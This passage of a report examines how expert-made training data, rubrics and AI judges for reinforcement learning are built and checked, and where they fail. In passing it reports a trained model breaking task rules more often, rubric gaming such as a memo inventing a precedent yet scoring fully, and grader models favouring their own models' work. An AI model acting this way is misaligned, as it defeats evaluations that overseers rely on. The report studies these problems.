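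The expert also has to work out the right answer, and doing so can change the task. *Investor's Last Exam* (2026), a test of investment research, gives the example of a company whose cash, expected income and unused credit seem to cover its needs. The expert then reads the conditions of the company's loans and realises that it may be unable to draw on the credit when it needs it. The expert adds this point to the question, the reference analysis and the rubric. Otherwise, the grader would accept the mistake a careless analyst would make.

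Investment bankers supplied the requests, files and rubrics for *BankerToolBench* (2026), whose tasks took human bankers an average of 5 hours and up to 21. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), experts created 480 tasks in banking, law and consulting, set in 33 simulated projects with an average of 166 files each. They ran leading models on their drafts so they could revise the tasks based on the models' mistakes. Both collections are tests, but the same kind of task can be used for training.

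After one training pass through 1,000 tasks in the computer shop, GLM 4.6, a large Chinese model, met every criterion on 36.8% of unseen tasks, up from 25.4%. It also improved by 4.5 to 7.4 percentage points on three outside tests.

Mehta and Chen later trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super separately on five sets of Surge's tasks, without any example solutions. After training on simulated companies, the model passed 27.5% of the tasks in AutomationBench, an outside test of office work, up from 14.8%. It had learned to look for information before acting, and the share of tasks in which it never opened the inbox or the chat fell from 74.3% to 41.2%. During training, changing something the model should have left alone reduced its reward to zero or less, which encouraged caution.

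Other results were less encouraging. Training on software tasks raised the score on one well-known coding test from 86.9% to 92.1% but made no difference on another. Training on charts raised the score on one outside test by about 6.5 percentage points when the model could use tools to measure the charts, but by less than 2 points without tools. A version trained on questions about documents also got better at AutomationBench, but it broke the task's rules in 40.0% of cases, up from 34.7%. Models can clearly learn useful habits from experts' tasks, but only the habits that the graders reward.

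### Will demand for this work last?

Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and companies that build environments, for the research group Epoch AI. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex software tasks cost as much as $20,000. The interviewees expected rapid growth in office-work tasks and longer tasks. They found it fairly easy to recruit experts but hard to manage them and maintain quality. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, counted over 35 companies founded to build them.

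In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, the company Mechanize makes an economic argument for expensive tasks. Barber and Denain report its estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing power for each RL task. Saving a few hundred dollars on a task makes little sense if a bad task wastes that computing power. Mechanize therefore predicts that developers will pay much more for each carefully made task. Mechanize would profit if they did, and its argument assumes that people make better tasks than software does.

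That assumption is already doubtful for programming, where training environments can be built from developers' existing work without commissioning more from experts. Microsoft started with 102 million code changes from the public site GitHub and narrowed them to 4.87 million that were linked to a reported problem. An AI agent then tried to rebuild the software as it was before each change. The original developers' tests served as the grader, since a correct repair should make the failing ones pass. After further checks, 265,617 environments remained.

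For office work, Microsoft used some environments that people had prepared, but its software also used short descriptions to generate more than 150 environments with 130,000 tasks. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes thousands of environments made by agents that plan a workspace, fill it with files and write the tasks. Another agent then reviews how models of different ability perform, and the rubrics are revised further.

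*ARISE-RL* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains one model, the writer, to produce tasks and rubrics for another, the solver. The writer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds in half of its attempts, so the tasks get harder as the solver improves. The writer must look up facts such as train times with a real tool before writing criteria about them. The average score of Qwen3.5-9B on four tests of research and planning rose from 0.477 to 0.569, higher than that of a Qwen model with more than forty times as many parameters. The researchers still relied on experts to calibrate the rubrics for their own new tests.

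The two forecasts are compatible up to a point, because spending on experts can grow while models write a larger share of the material. For rubrics, the evidence already favours a smaller human role, in which people supply a good answer and then check what the model has written. For environments, the question is still open because none of these studies compares the same model trained on expert-built and machine-built tasks at equal cost. Microsoft's experience suggests how the work may be divided. When it taught its model to follow complicated instructions, expert-written requests helped the model begin to learn this, and synthetic ones then covered many more situations. If that pattern holds elsewhere, developers will keep needing experts for whatever their models can't yet do, but perhaps not for long in any one field.

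## What errors and distortions does human reasoning data contain?

Experts make careless mistakes, misread questions, paste in chatbot text and disagree with one another, and all of this can end up in the data. The damage depends on the kind of error. In RL, occasional random grading errors do fairly little harm, but models learn less from problems whose reference answers are consistently wrong.

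### Wrong steps

A long trace will often contain an error even if its writer is careful. If each step is right with probability p and errors are independent, the chance that a trace of n steps contains no error is pⁿ. For a writer who gets 98% of steps right:

| Steps in the trace | Chance of no error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 92% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |

The writer would have to make only about one mistake in 390 steps, instead of one in 50, for 95% of 20-step traces to be free of errors.

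Real errors tend to cluster, though, because a writer who has misunderstood a theorem will probably misuse it more than once. Suppose one trace in ten comes from someone who gets a fifth of the steps wrong, and the rest have no errors. Average accuracy per step is still 98%, but now 90% of the 20-step traces contain no error, and the others contain about four each. So a vendor's average accuracy per step is a poor guide to how many of its traces are free of errors.

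An error's effect on the rest of the trace also matters. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Havrilla and Iyer found that language models tolerate many local slips in their training data but are very sensitive to errors that corrupt all the later steps. In the pencil problem, a tutor who writes 36 − 9 = 28 and then continues with 27 has made a local slip. If the tutor instead takes a quarter of 36 to be 12, every later line is wrong too.

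### Wrong and disputed answers

Some of the best evidence on experts' errors comes from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. It was made in a similar way to training data. Specialists wrote the questions, answers and solutions, with prize money on offer, and one of the two organisers was the vendor Scale AI. Outsiders can also check HLE's public questions, but not a developer's private data.

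Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) offered a $500,000 prize pool to collect questions for *Humanity's Last Exam*. They tested every submission on leading models first and sent only the questions the models failed, about 13,000 out of 70,000 attempts, to human reviewers. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if this would take more than five minutes.

In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, used AI and human reviewers to check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. It judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, and released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

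The organisers replied with their own audits, which found expert disagreement of 15.4% across the whole test and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25% when they counted every question with even one dissenting expert. Much of the gap between their figure and FutureHouse's may therefore come from the counting rule, though even the lower figure is high for an answer key.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and solution separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689.

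Some revisions concerned only the notation, the wording or the solution, so the 1,143 answers were not all wrong. Among the questions that did not pass unchanged, about half of the answers were valid, while 36.8% in mathematics and 38.2% in biology and medicine were definitely wrong. The written solutions were invalid more often, at 65.9% in mathematics, 66.4% in biology and medicine, and 70.3% in chemistry. In mathematics, then, at least 29% of the questions in this group had an invalid solution but an answer that the auditors did not judge wrong, and a buyer who checks only final answers would miss these.

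The corrections changed models' scores considerably. GPT-5.2's accuracy, for example, rose from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer the team had revised. The gain may be slightly inflated, since models helped find and repair the faults. But using the original questions for RL would have penalised many correct attempts.

### Paying for questions that models fail

A filter that keeps only questions that models fail removes most of the sound questions but hardly any with a wrong reference answer.

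HLE's filter let through about 19% of the attempts. If 5% of all attempts had a wrong reference answer, and all of these got through because no model gave the same wrong answer, they would make up 27% of what the reviewers received. If models were stronger and only 10% of attempts got through, the faulty ones would make up half. The 5% is only an assumption, and a model can match a wrong answer by chance, especially in a multiple-choice question. Still, as models improve, the same filter produces a set with a larger share of wrong answers, unless the human review improves too.

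The payment also gives writers less reason to look for their own mistakes, since a mistake can be what makes a question pass. Ambiguous wording or an obscure convention can have the same effect. The reviewers are then the main safeguard, and five minutes is very little time to check the hardest questions. The experts who wrote APEX-Agents made better use of models' failures by going back to revise their drafts.

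### Text written by chatbots

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West made an early estimate of how often paid annotators use chatbots. Around 1 June 2023, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $1 each to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries by 44 workers.

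Commercial detectors did badly on such texts, so the researchers trained their own detector. The examples of human writing were the abstracts themselves and 128 summaries from a study done before ChatGPT existed. For machine writing, the researchers gave ChatGPT the workers' instructions and had it produce 320 summaries. The detector correctly classified 99% of the examples held back from training.

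The detector classified 21 of the 46 new summaries as machine-written, or 15 with a stricter threshold, which gives the estimate of 33% to 46%. The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the detector classified all five as human-written. Pasting alone was weak evidence of machine writing, because many workers pasted phrases from the original abstract. But 13 pasted summaries had hardly any text in common with the abstract, and the detector classified 10 of them as machine-written.

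With so few summaries, the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to three-fifths. The estimate also comes from anonymous workers doing a dull task that ChatGPT already did well, so it can't be applied to a mathematician or lawyer on a vendor's platform today. An expert has more to lose if the vendor discovers the chatbot use, but the time saved is also more valuable. In 2023 a chatbot was little help with a hard proof, but current models can write one, so the temptation now extends to work that once required a specialist.

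Chatbot text can be useful for SFT, since small models often learn more from machine-written traces than from human ones. But when annotators submit it, the developer pays an expert's rate for text it could have generated itself and loses an independent check. If an annotator copies a model's mistake into a reference answer, the model in training may well make the same mistake and earn a reward for it.

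### Reasoning written backwards

The polished solution for n² + n + 41 justified its answer without showing how anyone would find it. A physician can do the same when writing up a case after a biopsy has confirmed lymphoma. The trace mentions the weight loss and night sweats and reaches the diagnosis in six steps. It leaves out the two weeks the physician spent treating the patient for an infection, and the test result that changed the physician's mind. Each sentence may be true, but the trace doesn't show how the physician chose between two plausible diagnoses.

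Backward reasoning is hard to measure, because a finished text doesn't show the order in which its writer had the ideas. The audit of HLE offers some indirect evidence. Contributors wrote their solutions to support answers they had already submitted or were about to submit, and the auditors' list of defects includes circular reasoning and missing assumptions. Missing information was the most common defect in the revised solutions in mathematics (40.1%) and in biology and medicine (45.0%). Writers can leave gaps for other reasons, such as haste or expecting a specialist to fill them in, so these figures don't measure how often backward reasoning occurs.

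In mathematics, a reconstructed argument can still be a valid proof, and the reader can check it without knowing how the author found it. In medicine and law, a skilled professional can usually find respectable reasons for either of two opposite conclusions, so a convincing justification is weaker evidence that the conclusion is right.

### Disagreement between experts

Two doctors may disagree because one of them has made a mistake and would admit it if the other pointed it out. They may also have understood an incomplete question differently. For example, a question may ask for the dose of a drug without mentioning how well the patient's kidneys work, which can affect the right dose. Or they may agree on all the facts but weigh them differently when deciding whether an 85-year-old should have a risky operation. Better checking removes mistakes and fuller questions prevent misunderstandings,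 but differences of judgement remain.

The usual statistics combine all of these. HLE's 18% figure for biology, chemistry and health includes both cases where an expert caught a real error and cases where the expert would have answered differently.

Zhai and colleagues separated wrong answers from undecided ones. Among answers that did not pass unchanged, fewer than 4% were undecided in mathematics, compared with between two-thirds and three-quarters in physics, engineering and the humanities. Part of this difference comes from their procedure, because they left questions undecided in fields where correctness depends on subjective conventions. The figures therefore don't show how often specialists in those fields disagree.

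Even a technical question can be open to interpretation. One HLE question concerned speculative decoding, a way to speed up text generation in which one model proposes tokens and another accepts or rejects them. It asked what share of the proposals the second model would accept if both were the same model. The original answer was less than 1, because the hardware calculates the two passes slightly differently. The auditors counted this as an error and changed the answer to exactly 1, the theoretical value, though an engineer who measures real systems could defend the original.

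Questions with more than one defensible answer are common in law and management. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, classified 339 of 615 questions from business-school cases as subjective. One asks for a Supreme Court opinion on a patent settlement between two drug companies. Another asks whether a hospital should promote a brilliant clinician who doesn't fit its collaborative culture. Judges publish dissents on questions like the first, and hospital boards surely argue about the second, but each question's rubric comes from a single instructor's solution. The researchers consider partial credit the fairer measure for subjective questions. Partial credit helps an answer that covers most of the instructor's points, but not one that reaches a different but equally defensible conclusion.

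A developer who uses such a rubric in RL rewards the model for matching one expert's opinion. But discarding items on which experts can't agree, as ProcessBench did, would remove many of the cases in medicine or law where professional judgement matters most.

### Narrow sources

All the experts on a project can agree on an answer that still reflects where they come from. HLE's contributors came from 50 countries, which is broad for a project of this kind, but they had to write in English, and the organisers' auditors were in the United States. The number of countries also doesn't show how many contributors came from each. For commercial data, even the number of countries is usually missing.

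The language requirement excludes some experts and changes what others write. A mathematician who thinks in Portuguese has to translate their reasoning as well as solve the problem, which gives them another reason to tidy it up. In law, country matters more than language. A rubric that awards five points for stating an appeal deadline can only be right for one legal system, and a model could learn that deadline as if it applied everywhere.

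Schools of thought are harder to notice because their members tend to take the same things for granted. One of the business-school questions is how an executive at a multinational's foreign subsidiary should handle a conflict between headquarters and local workplace norms. An instructor trained at headquarters and one trained in the subsidiary's country could easily write different model solutions, but nobody would see the disagreement if the dataset contained only one of them.

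### Which faults harm a model?

Researchers have mostly tested faults in grading and reference answers, which are easy to introduce on purpose. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), who all work for the vendor Handshake AI, trained models with RL on 374 short programming problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. Each problem had three tests. The table shows Qwen3 8B's best score on other problems with correct grading, where 100 means that its programs passed every test. The model scored 48.7 before training.

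| Errors in grading during training | Best score |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0 |
| 10% chance of reversing all results for a problem | 89.1 |
| 10% chance of reversing one test's results for every attempt | 89.3 |
| 10% chance of reversing all of one attempt's results | 86.4 |
| 10% chance of reversing each single result | 85.4 |
| A 30-billion-parameter model predicts the results | 87.1 |
| A 4-billion-parameter model predicts the results | 70.4 |

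Most of the rows with errors are based on only one or two training runs, so small differences mean little. When the researchers varied the chance of reversing all results for a problem, the score fell by at most about one percentage point at error rates up to 20%, although the data are also consistent with a drop of nearly three. At 40%, the score fell substantially.

A short calculation shows why the model can still learn despite such reversals. Reversing every result for a problem reverses the comparison between attempts, which flips the sign of the training signal. If this happens with probability p, the average signal is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, ignoring the limits that training puts on each update. At p = 0.2, the average signal keeps 60% of its strength and still points in the right direction.

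The last two rows of the table suggest that the balance of errors may matter as well as their rate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) cites evidence that an imbalance between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones can cause a model's responses to collapse into a narrow range.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier reports that a Qwen mathematics model improved a great deal even when all its reference answers were wrong. They rechecked those answers with GPT-5 Pro and a second model, checked samples by hand, and found that at least 16% of the answers were right. After removing these, they trained the model again on 12,769 problems with truly wrong answers. Its accuracy was 9.0% lower on MATH problems and 10.0% lower on AIME than after training on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for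 putting an answer in the required format.

The model itself had produced the wrong answers used in this experiment. It could easily produce them again, so it received far more reward than with correct answers, and training gave it less incentive to explore other answers. An annotator who submits a chatbot's mistake as the reference answer could cause the same problem. Using random numbers as answers did even more harm, leaving the model worse than before training, perhaps because training strongly reinforces the rare attempt that happens to match.

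Their second experiment used real human mistakes from BIRD, a large set of questions about databases with queries written by annotators. Zhu and Kang took a random sample of 600 and had to correct 372 of them (62%). One of them or a colleague proposed each correction, and another person verified it. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, were 5.7% to 12.1% more accurate after training on the corrected sample than after training on the original. A training method designed to compensate for wrong rewards did not reliably close the gap.

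The two teams are closer on low error rates, where Zhu and Kang found a loss of only 1.5% with 10% of the mathematics answers wrong. The main difference is that Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a later correct grade could undo the effect of a wrong one. They say their experiments do not cover a grader that consistently makes the same mistakes. A mistake in an expert's answer key stays the same each time the problem comes up, so Zhu and Kang's results are the better guide to human data. On this evidence, a developer should worry more about an expert who repeats one misunderstanding across many tasks than about a grader that makes occasional random errors.

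In SFT, Gemma 2B's accuracy on MATH kept falling as Chandra and colleagues raised the share of thoroughly flawed traces.

Mathematics problems and database queries have the same correct answers in every country, so these experiments can't measure the harm from narrow sources or from treating one expert's judgement as the truth. An ordinary test may not detect that harm either. If the same lawyers write the training data and the test, a model that has learned only their way of reasoning will score very well.

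## How do pipelines control quality, and how well do the controls work?

Vendors and developers check for these faults at several points, from a worker's application to the buyer's final spot check. These controls are fairly good at keeping out unqualified people and careless work, but worse at catching mistakes that two competent reviewers both make. Long outputs and strong models also make reviewing harder.

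### From application to acceptance

The fullest descriptions of quality control come from projects that built tests for models. These projects probably check each item more carefully than a vendor filling a large order does. Together, their descriptions show what can happen to a single item, such as a task a lawyer might contribute in which a model must advise a client about an appeal.

Quality control begins with screening applicants. For a test of office work from 44 occupations, OpenAI required at least four years in the occupation and a résumé with evidence of recognition, promotion and management. Applicants then had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report in *GDPval* that fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks, and that the average expert had 14 years of experience. According to Contrary Research,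 Mercor uses an AI agent to interview applicants, and some roles also require a written exercise on a prompt, a response and a rubric. Such an exercise is closer to the actual job than an interview is.

The next controls are a written guideline and a pilot round. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues had people judge whether a model's output met a given criterion. Under the guideline, annotators had to accept a paraphrase, but not a remark that left out a required number or condition. They could not count an agent's plan to do something as having done it, and they had to flag an ambiguous criterion instead of guessing. Four professional teams competed in a pilot on research reports and five in a pilot on coding. The researchers hired the most accurate team from each pilot, reviewed its mistakes with it and clarified the guideline.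 In the lawyer's case, a pilot might show that some reviewers count the appeal deadline from the date of the judgment and others from the date the client received it.

The lawyer then submits the request, the case file and a finished memo. For GDPval, OpenAI's models screened each submission for missing files, the wrong occupation or a task that appeared to take only five minutes. Experts could overrule the models. A generalist then checked that the project's formal requirements were met, and a specialist checked that a colleague could do the task with the files provided. A third reviewer sent comments back until the task was good enough. Each task had five human reviews on average. OpenAI's researchers had read all the early tasks and trained the best contributors as reviewers. The best reviewers became lead reviewers, who chose and mentored others.

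After a model attempts the task, people may have to grade the result. Peng and colleagues had a hired team and an internal group each label all 2,458 of their items without seeing the other's labels or any AI verdict. The researchers then resolved every disagreement by going back to the output and the wording of the criterion.

Finally, the buyer decides whether to accept the work. OpenAI's researchers regularly checked tasks that reviewers had already approved. A buyer can also test reference answers automatically, as Microsoft does with its blind comparison. Some faults still get through. The experts who later graded GDPval's outputs rated about 8% of the tasks as underspecified.

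### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Double annotation produces a percentage of agreement, which can look better than it is. Suppose two reviewers each check the same 100 steps of a model's solutions:

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 80 | 10 |
| First reviewer rejects | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 85 steps. But the first accepts 90 steps and the second accepts 85, so they would often agree even if each handed out verdicts at random at those rates. Both would accept 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the steps and both would reject 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, which makes 78% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the reviewers covered:

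κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ) = (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low value reflects a real problem, because the purpose of the review is to find bad steps, and both reviewers rejected only 5 of the 20 steps that at least one of them rejected.

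The two groups in Peng and colleagues' project agreed on 90.4% of the items, with a kappa of 0.81. Their labels split almost evenly between "satisfied" and "not satisfied", so chance agreement was about 50%. The coding items were much less balanced, with 698 of 843 labeled "satisfied". If the groups agreed on 90% of those too, kappa for coding alone would be about 0.65.

GDPval's graders compared two pieces of work and chose the better one or declared a tie. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting a tie as half agreement with either choice. Coin tosses would produce 50% agreement, so the experts got only about two-fifths of the way from chance to full agreement, even though each comparison took over an hour on average. Some of the disagreement was surely about taste, since graders also considered style and layout.

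Even a high kappa doesn't mean the labels are right. Two lawyers who learned the same outdated rule will give the same wrong answer, and adjudicators who review only disagreements will never see it.

### Gold items

A gold item, a task with a known answer used to test annotators, can expose a mistake that annotators share, if the known answer is right. OpenAI's entry test for PRM800K was a rough measure, with 30 gold items and a 75% pass mark. If each item is an independent trial, a labeller who would match 80% of gold answers in the long run fails about one time in four, and one who would match 65% passes about one time in eight. Lightman and colleagues used the results of later gold items to dismiss labellers and to write teaching material about common mistakes.

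Adding gold items helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a company that pays a bonus to annotators who pass a test on n gold items. Annotators can respond to a more accurate test by reducing their effort until they are only just above the pass mark, where the result remains uncertain. The variance of the outcome then shrinks only in proportion to 1 ÷ √(n log n), rather than exponentially, as it would if annotators always worked equally hard. At that rate, going from 25 gold items to 100 reduces the variance by a factor of about 2.4.

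The same model implies that gold items need undisputed answers and must look like the rest of the work. Liu and colleagues tested this with 90 people on Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants, who chose between pairs of responses. Some gold items were ordinary pairs that an automatic scorer had scored with high confidence. Others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The ordinary pairs were better at separating accurate annotators from inaccurate ones.

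The researchers leave open how far their results apply to reasoning tasks, and there are several reasons for doubt. They recommend a few tens to a hundred gold items, but a GDPval task takes an expert seven hours on average, so thirty would take one expert more than five working weeks. Items with undisputed answers also tend to be easy, so they test a lawyer's attention more than their judgement. A written argument can be sound in ways that the answer key does not anticipate. Specialists are also likely to remember an unusual problem or mention it to a colleague, so a vendor can't reuse it for long.

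OpenAI avoided most of these difficulties because its labellers judged existing steps instead of writing their own. The researchers marked which steps a labeller could reasonably reject, then checked that labellers consistently rejected those steps. Gold items are therefore more practical for people who review long reasoning than for people who write it.

### AI judges compared with people

A judge model can check every item, whereas having senior reviewers do so would be far too expensive. In a June 2026 study, Peng and colleagues tested 18 models as judges of research reports and records of coding agents' work. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often a judge recognises satisfied criteria and how often it recognises unsatisfied ones. A judge that always answered "satisfied" would be right on 83% of the coding items, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

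| | Research reports | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the output (tokens) | 7,100 | 49,400 |
| Best judge model | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |

The best model judge did about as well as people on reports. On coding, it did worse than the hired specialists but better than the internal group. The comparison somewhat favours the people because the final labels came from their work, so any mistake both groups made counts as correct. Newer models may do better.

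Most of the judges' errors came from accepting partial evidence as enough or adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. In one example, the criterion was that an agent must not reveal its hidden instructions. When a user asked for a secret key, the agent refused, explaining that a strict rule forbade it to expose secrets. The judge approved because the agent had kept the key secret, even though the agent's explanation revealed one of its hidden instructions.

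How a developer uses the judge also matters. Asking about four or five criteria at once saves money, but on the coding records it lowered every tested model's score, often by more than ten points. Taking a majority of three to five verdicts helped, but further votes added little.

Different judges also make different mistakes. Among three leading models, the errors overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding. This suggests that a developer could use two judges, send the criteria they disagree on to a person, and accept the rest. If each judge gets 8% of the criteria wrong, and both are wrong on 16% of the criteria that at least one gets wrong, they will disagree on about 12% of all criteria and make the same mistake on about 2%.

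### Judges that contradict themselves

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same answer. In *RAR²*, a November 2026 paper from Tencent and three universities, Yin, Huang and colleagues had models grade the same 100 answers to finance and law questions four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave the same total score all four times to 76% of the answers, Claude Opus 5 to 62%, and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash to 40%.

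In RL, this means that training can favour one of two equally good answers just because the judge happened to approve it. Yin and colleagues have the judge assess each answer K times on each criterion, then estimate how much of the difference between answers is real:

ρ = σ²_B ÷ (σ²_B + σ²_W ÷ K)

- σ²_B is the variance between answers in their underlying chance of passing.
- σ²_W is the variance of repeated verdicts on the same answer.
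- ρ is the share of the variance in average verdicts that comes from real differences between answers.

If σ²_B is 0.02 and σ²_W is 0.20, a single verdict gives a ρ of 0.09 and five verdicts give 0.33. The method normally keeps a criterion only if there is at least a 55% probability that ρ is 0.5 or higher. But it always keeps criteria that have very large weights or too little evidence.

On HealthBench, criteria with unstable verdicts made up more than 40% of the training signal. Qwen3-4B, a small model, scored 46.2% when five verdicts were averaged on every criterion, and filtering raised this to 49.7%. Removing the same share of criteria at random lowered the score to 43.1%, and a stricter filter that removed a quarter of the criteria lowered it to 44.6%. The gain therefore depended on removing the right criteria and not too many of them.

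A judge can give consistent verdicts that are wrong. When the researchers made the judge always choose the most probable next token, its verdicts became more consistent, but its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than at high reasoning effort.

The paper claims that the filtered signal agrees with human experts more than 95% of the time. With the main judge on the finance and law questions, agreement rose from 72% before filtering to 96% after, but the two figures use different labels. For the unfiltered signal, experts could only pass or fail an answer on each criterion. For the filtered signal, they could also say that the criterion should be dropped, and matching drops counted as agreement. Dropping verdicts can't account for the whole improvement, because the filter dropped only about 15% of them, while pass-or-fail conflicts with the experts fell from 28% of all verdicts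 to 2%. The experts' final labels also varied slightly between judges, although the items were the same, so the judges' verdicts may have influenced the experts.

A blind comparison is better evidence that the method works. Experts compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. On HealthBench, they preferred the answer from the model trained with filtering in 72 of 100 pairs and the other model's answer in 9. On finance and law questions, they preferred the filtered model's answer in 79 of 100 pairs and the other's in 18.

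### Pay and time

Pay can affect quality by attracting better people and by making workers try harder. Experiments have mostly tested the second effect. In two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, published in 2009, higher pay made people do more work but not better work. People who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money did not motivate them further. However, a quota system worked better than paying for each task.

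*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) tested bonuses for good work on the same site and found that they improved quality, but only on some tasks. This is plausible, since a bonus can help only if extra effort improves the result. A bonus can get someone labelling steps to read more slowly and find more errors, but it won't help them recognise an error in a theorem they have never studied.

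There is much less evidence about how pay affects experts, and the results from Mechanical Turk may not apply to them. A surgeon can earn good money elsewhere, so the pay rate probably affects who applies more than how carefully they work. With more strong applicants, a project can be as selective as GDPval was. Without a good measure of quality, a bonus can reward mistakes, as the prizes for Humanity's Last Exam could.

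Time limits determine how much a reviewer can check. Peng and colleagues' annotation took about 500 hours, or roughly 12 minutes per finished label. The coding items came from 210 tasks. If each task had one record of average length, reading every record once at 225 words a minute would take about 570 hours, more than the whole project took for both groups and both kinds of output. The annotators must have searched or skimmed, which is reasonable when a criterion concerns one command but risky when it requires that something never happen. A vendor that sets a short time limit on such work in effect asks reviewers to skim, regardless of its guidelines.

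### When the model is better than the reviewer

All these controls depend on somebody being able to recognise a good answer. In GDPval, experts agreed with each other less about stronger models' work, because it was harder to tell from a professional's. By autumn 2025, the best model's work equalled or beat the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. At that level, more review by the same experts may not help, because their disagreements may no longer indicate which answer has a mistake.

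AI assistance can extend what a reviewer is able to check. A model can find the relevant passage in a long record, test a calculation or suggest a possible error, leaving the reviewer a much narrower question to settle. But the reviewer may just go along with the model. Peng and colleagues therefore forbade their annotators to look at any judge's verdict, and Patel and colleagues had three annotators write their own rubrics and grade answers before seeing the automated versions. Independent review takes more work because people have to do the whole task themselves. A pipeline could use it for a random sample and assisted review for everything else.

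GDPval's automated grader also shows why a developer should be careful about using its own model as the assistant. The grader, based on OpenAI's GPT-5, agreed with experts 66% of the time overall, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. But it agreed with experts less often on the work of OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own responses.

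### Formal proof as a substitute for review

In mathematics, a computer can replace much of the review. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules. Nobody has to understand the proof to know it is valid, so this works even if the model is better at mathematics than any available reviewer. According to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October came with computer-checkable proof code. The others still need a reader who can follow the argument, or someone to formalise it.

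The program checks the proof only against the formal statement, which may differ from what the author meant. In Lean, ordinary division of natural numbers rounds down, so a quarter of 37 pencils comes out as 9. A proof that used this result could be valid and still answer the wrong question. A mathematician therefore has to read the definitions and the theorem, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

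A computer can check software in the same way if someone writes a precise specification of what the program must do, but most programming tasks used for training have only tests, which cover the cases their author thought of. In physics, engineering and finance, a computer can check the mathematics but not whether the assumptions, such as the sales forecast in a company valuation, are realistic.

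No program can check the central judgements of law, medicine, management and the humanities. A program can calculate a dose from a patient's weight, but it can't prove that the patient should take the drug. Developers use rubrics and judge models instead. Patel and colleagues point out that rubric scoring generally doesn't look for false statements outside the listed criteria, a gap that a formal proof does not have. A legal memo on an appeal could give the right deadline, invent a precedent and still get full marks, unless the lawyer who wrote the rubric had included a penalty for invented precedents.

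## What are the pay and working conditions of the people who make the data?

Pay ranges from several hundred dollars an hour for some lawyers to a few hundred dollars a month for data labellers in Kenya. Most of the work is temporary, and many people also work unpaid hours.

### Who does which work

Professionals with degrees or long experience write the data that developers now pay most for. *你可能會是下個目標* (Dzieza, 2026), a reposted Verge feature based on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes how they divide the work. Some write rubrics, and others write the ideal answer to go with them. Others write reasoning traces in the strict sense, explaining each step towards that answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. On projects that Mercor calls "world-building", groups of bankers, teachers or lawyers play the staff of an invented company and produce a hundred or more documents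 for it. One worker described doing this for several 16-hour days. A second team then looks for tasks there that a model can't do.

Generalist raters do work that requires care but no particular degree. They compare search results, check a chatbot's facts and tone, or tag what appears in a video. Many in the United States work on Google's products through vendors such as Telus and GlobalLogic. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, cites a fact-checker who has five minutes per task and compares the job to factory work.

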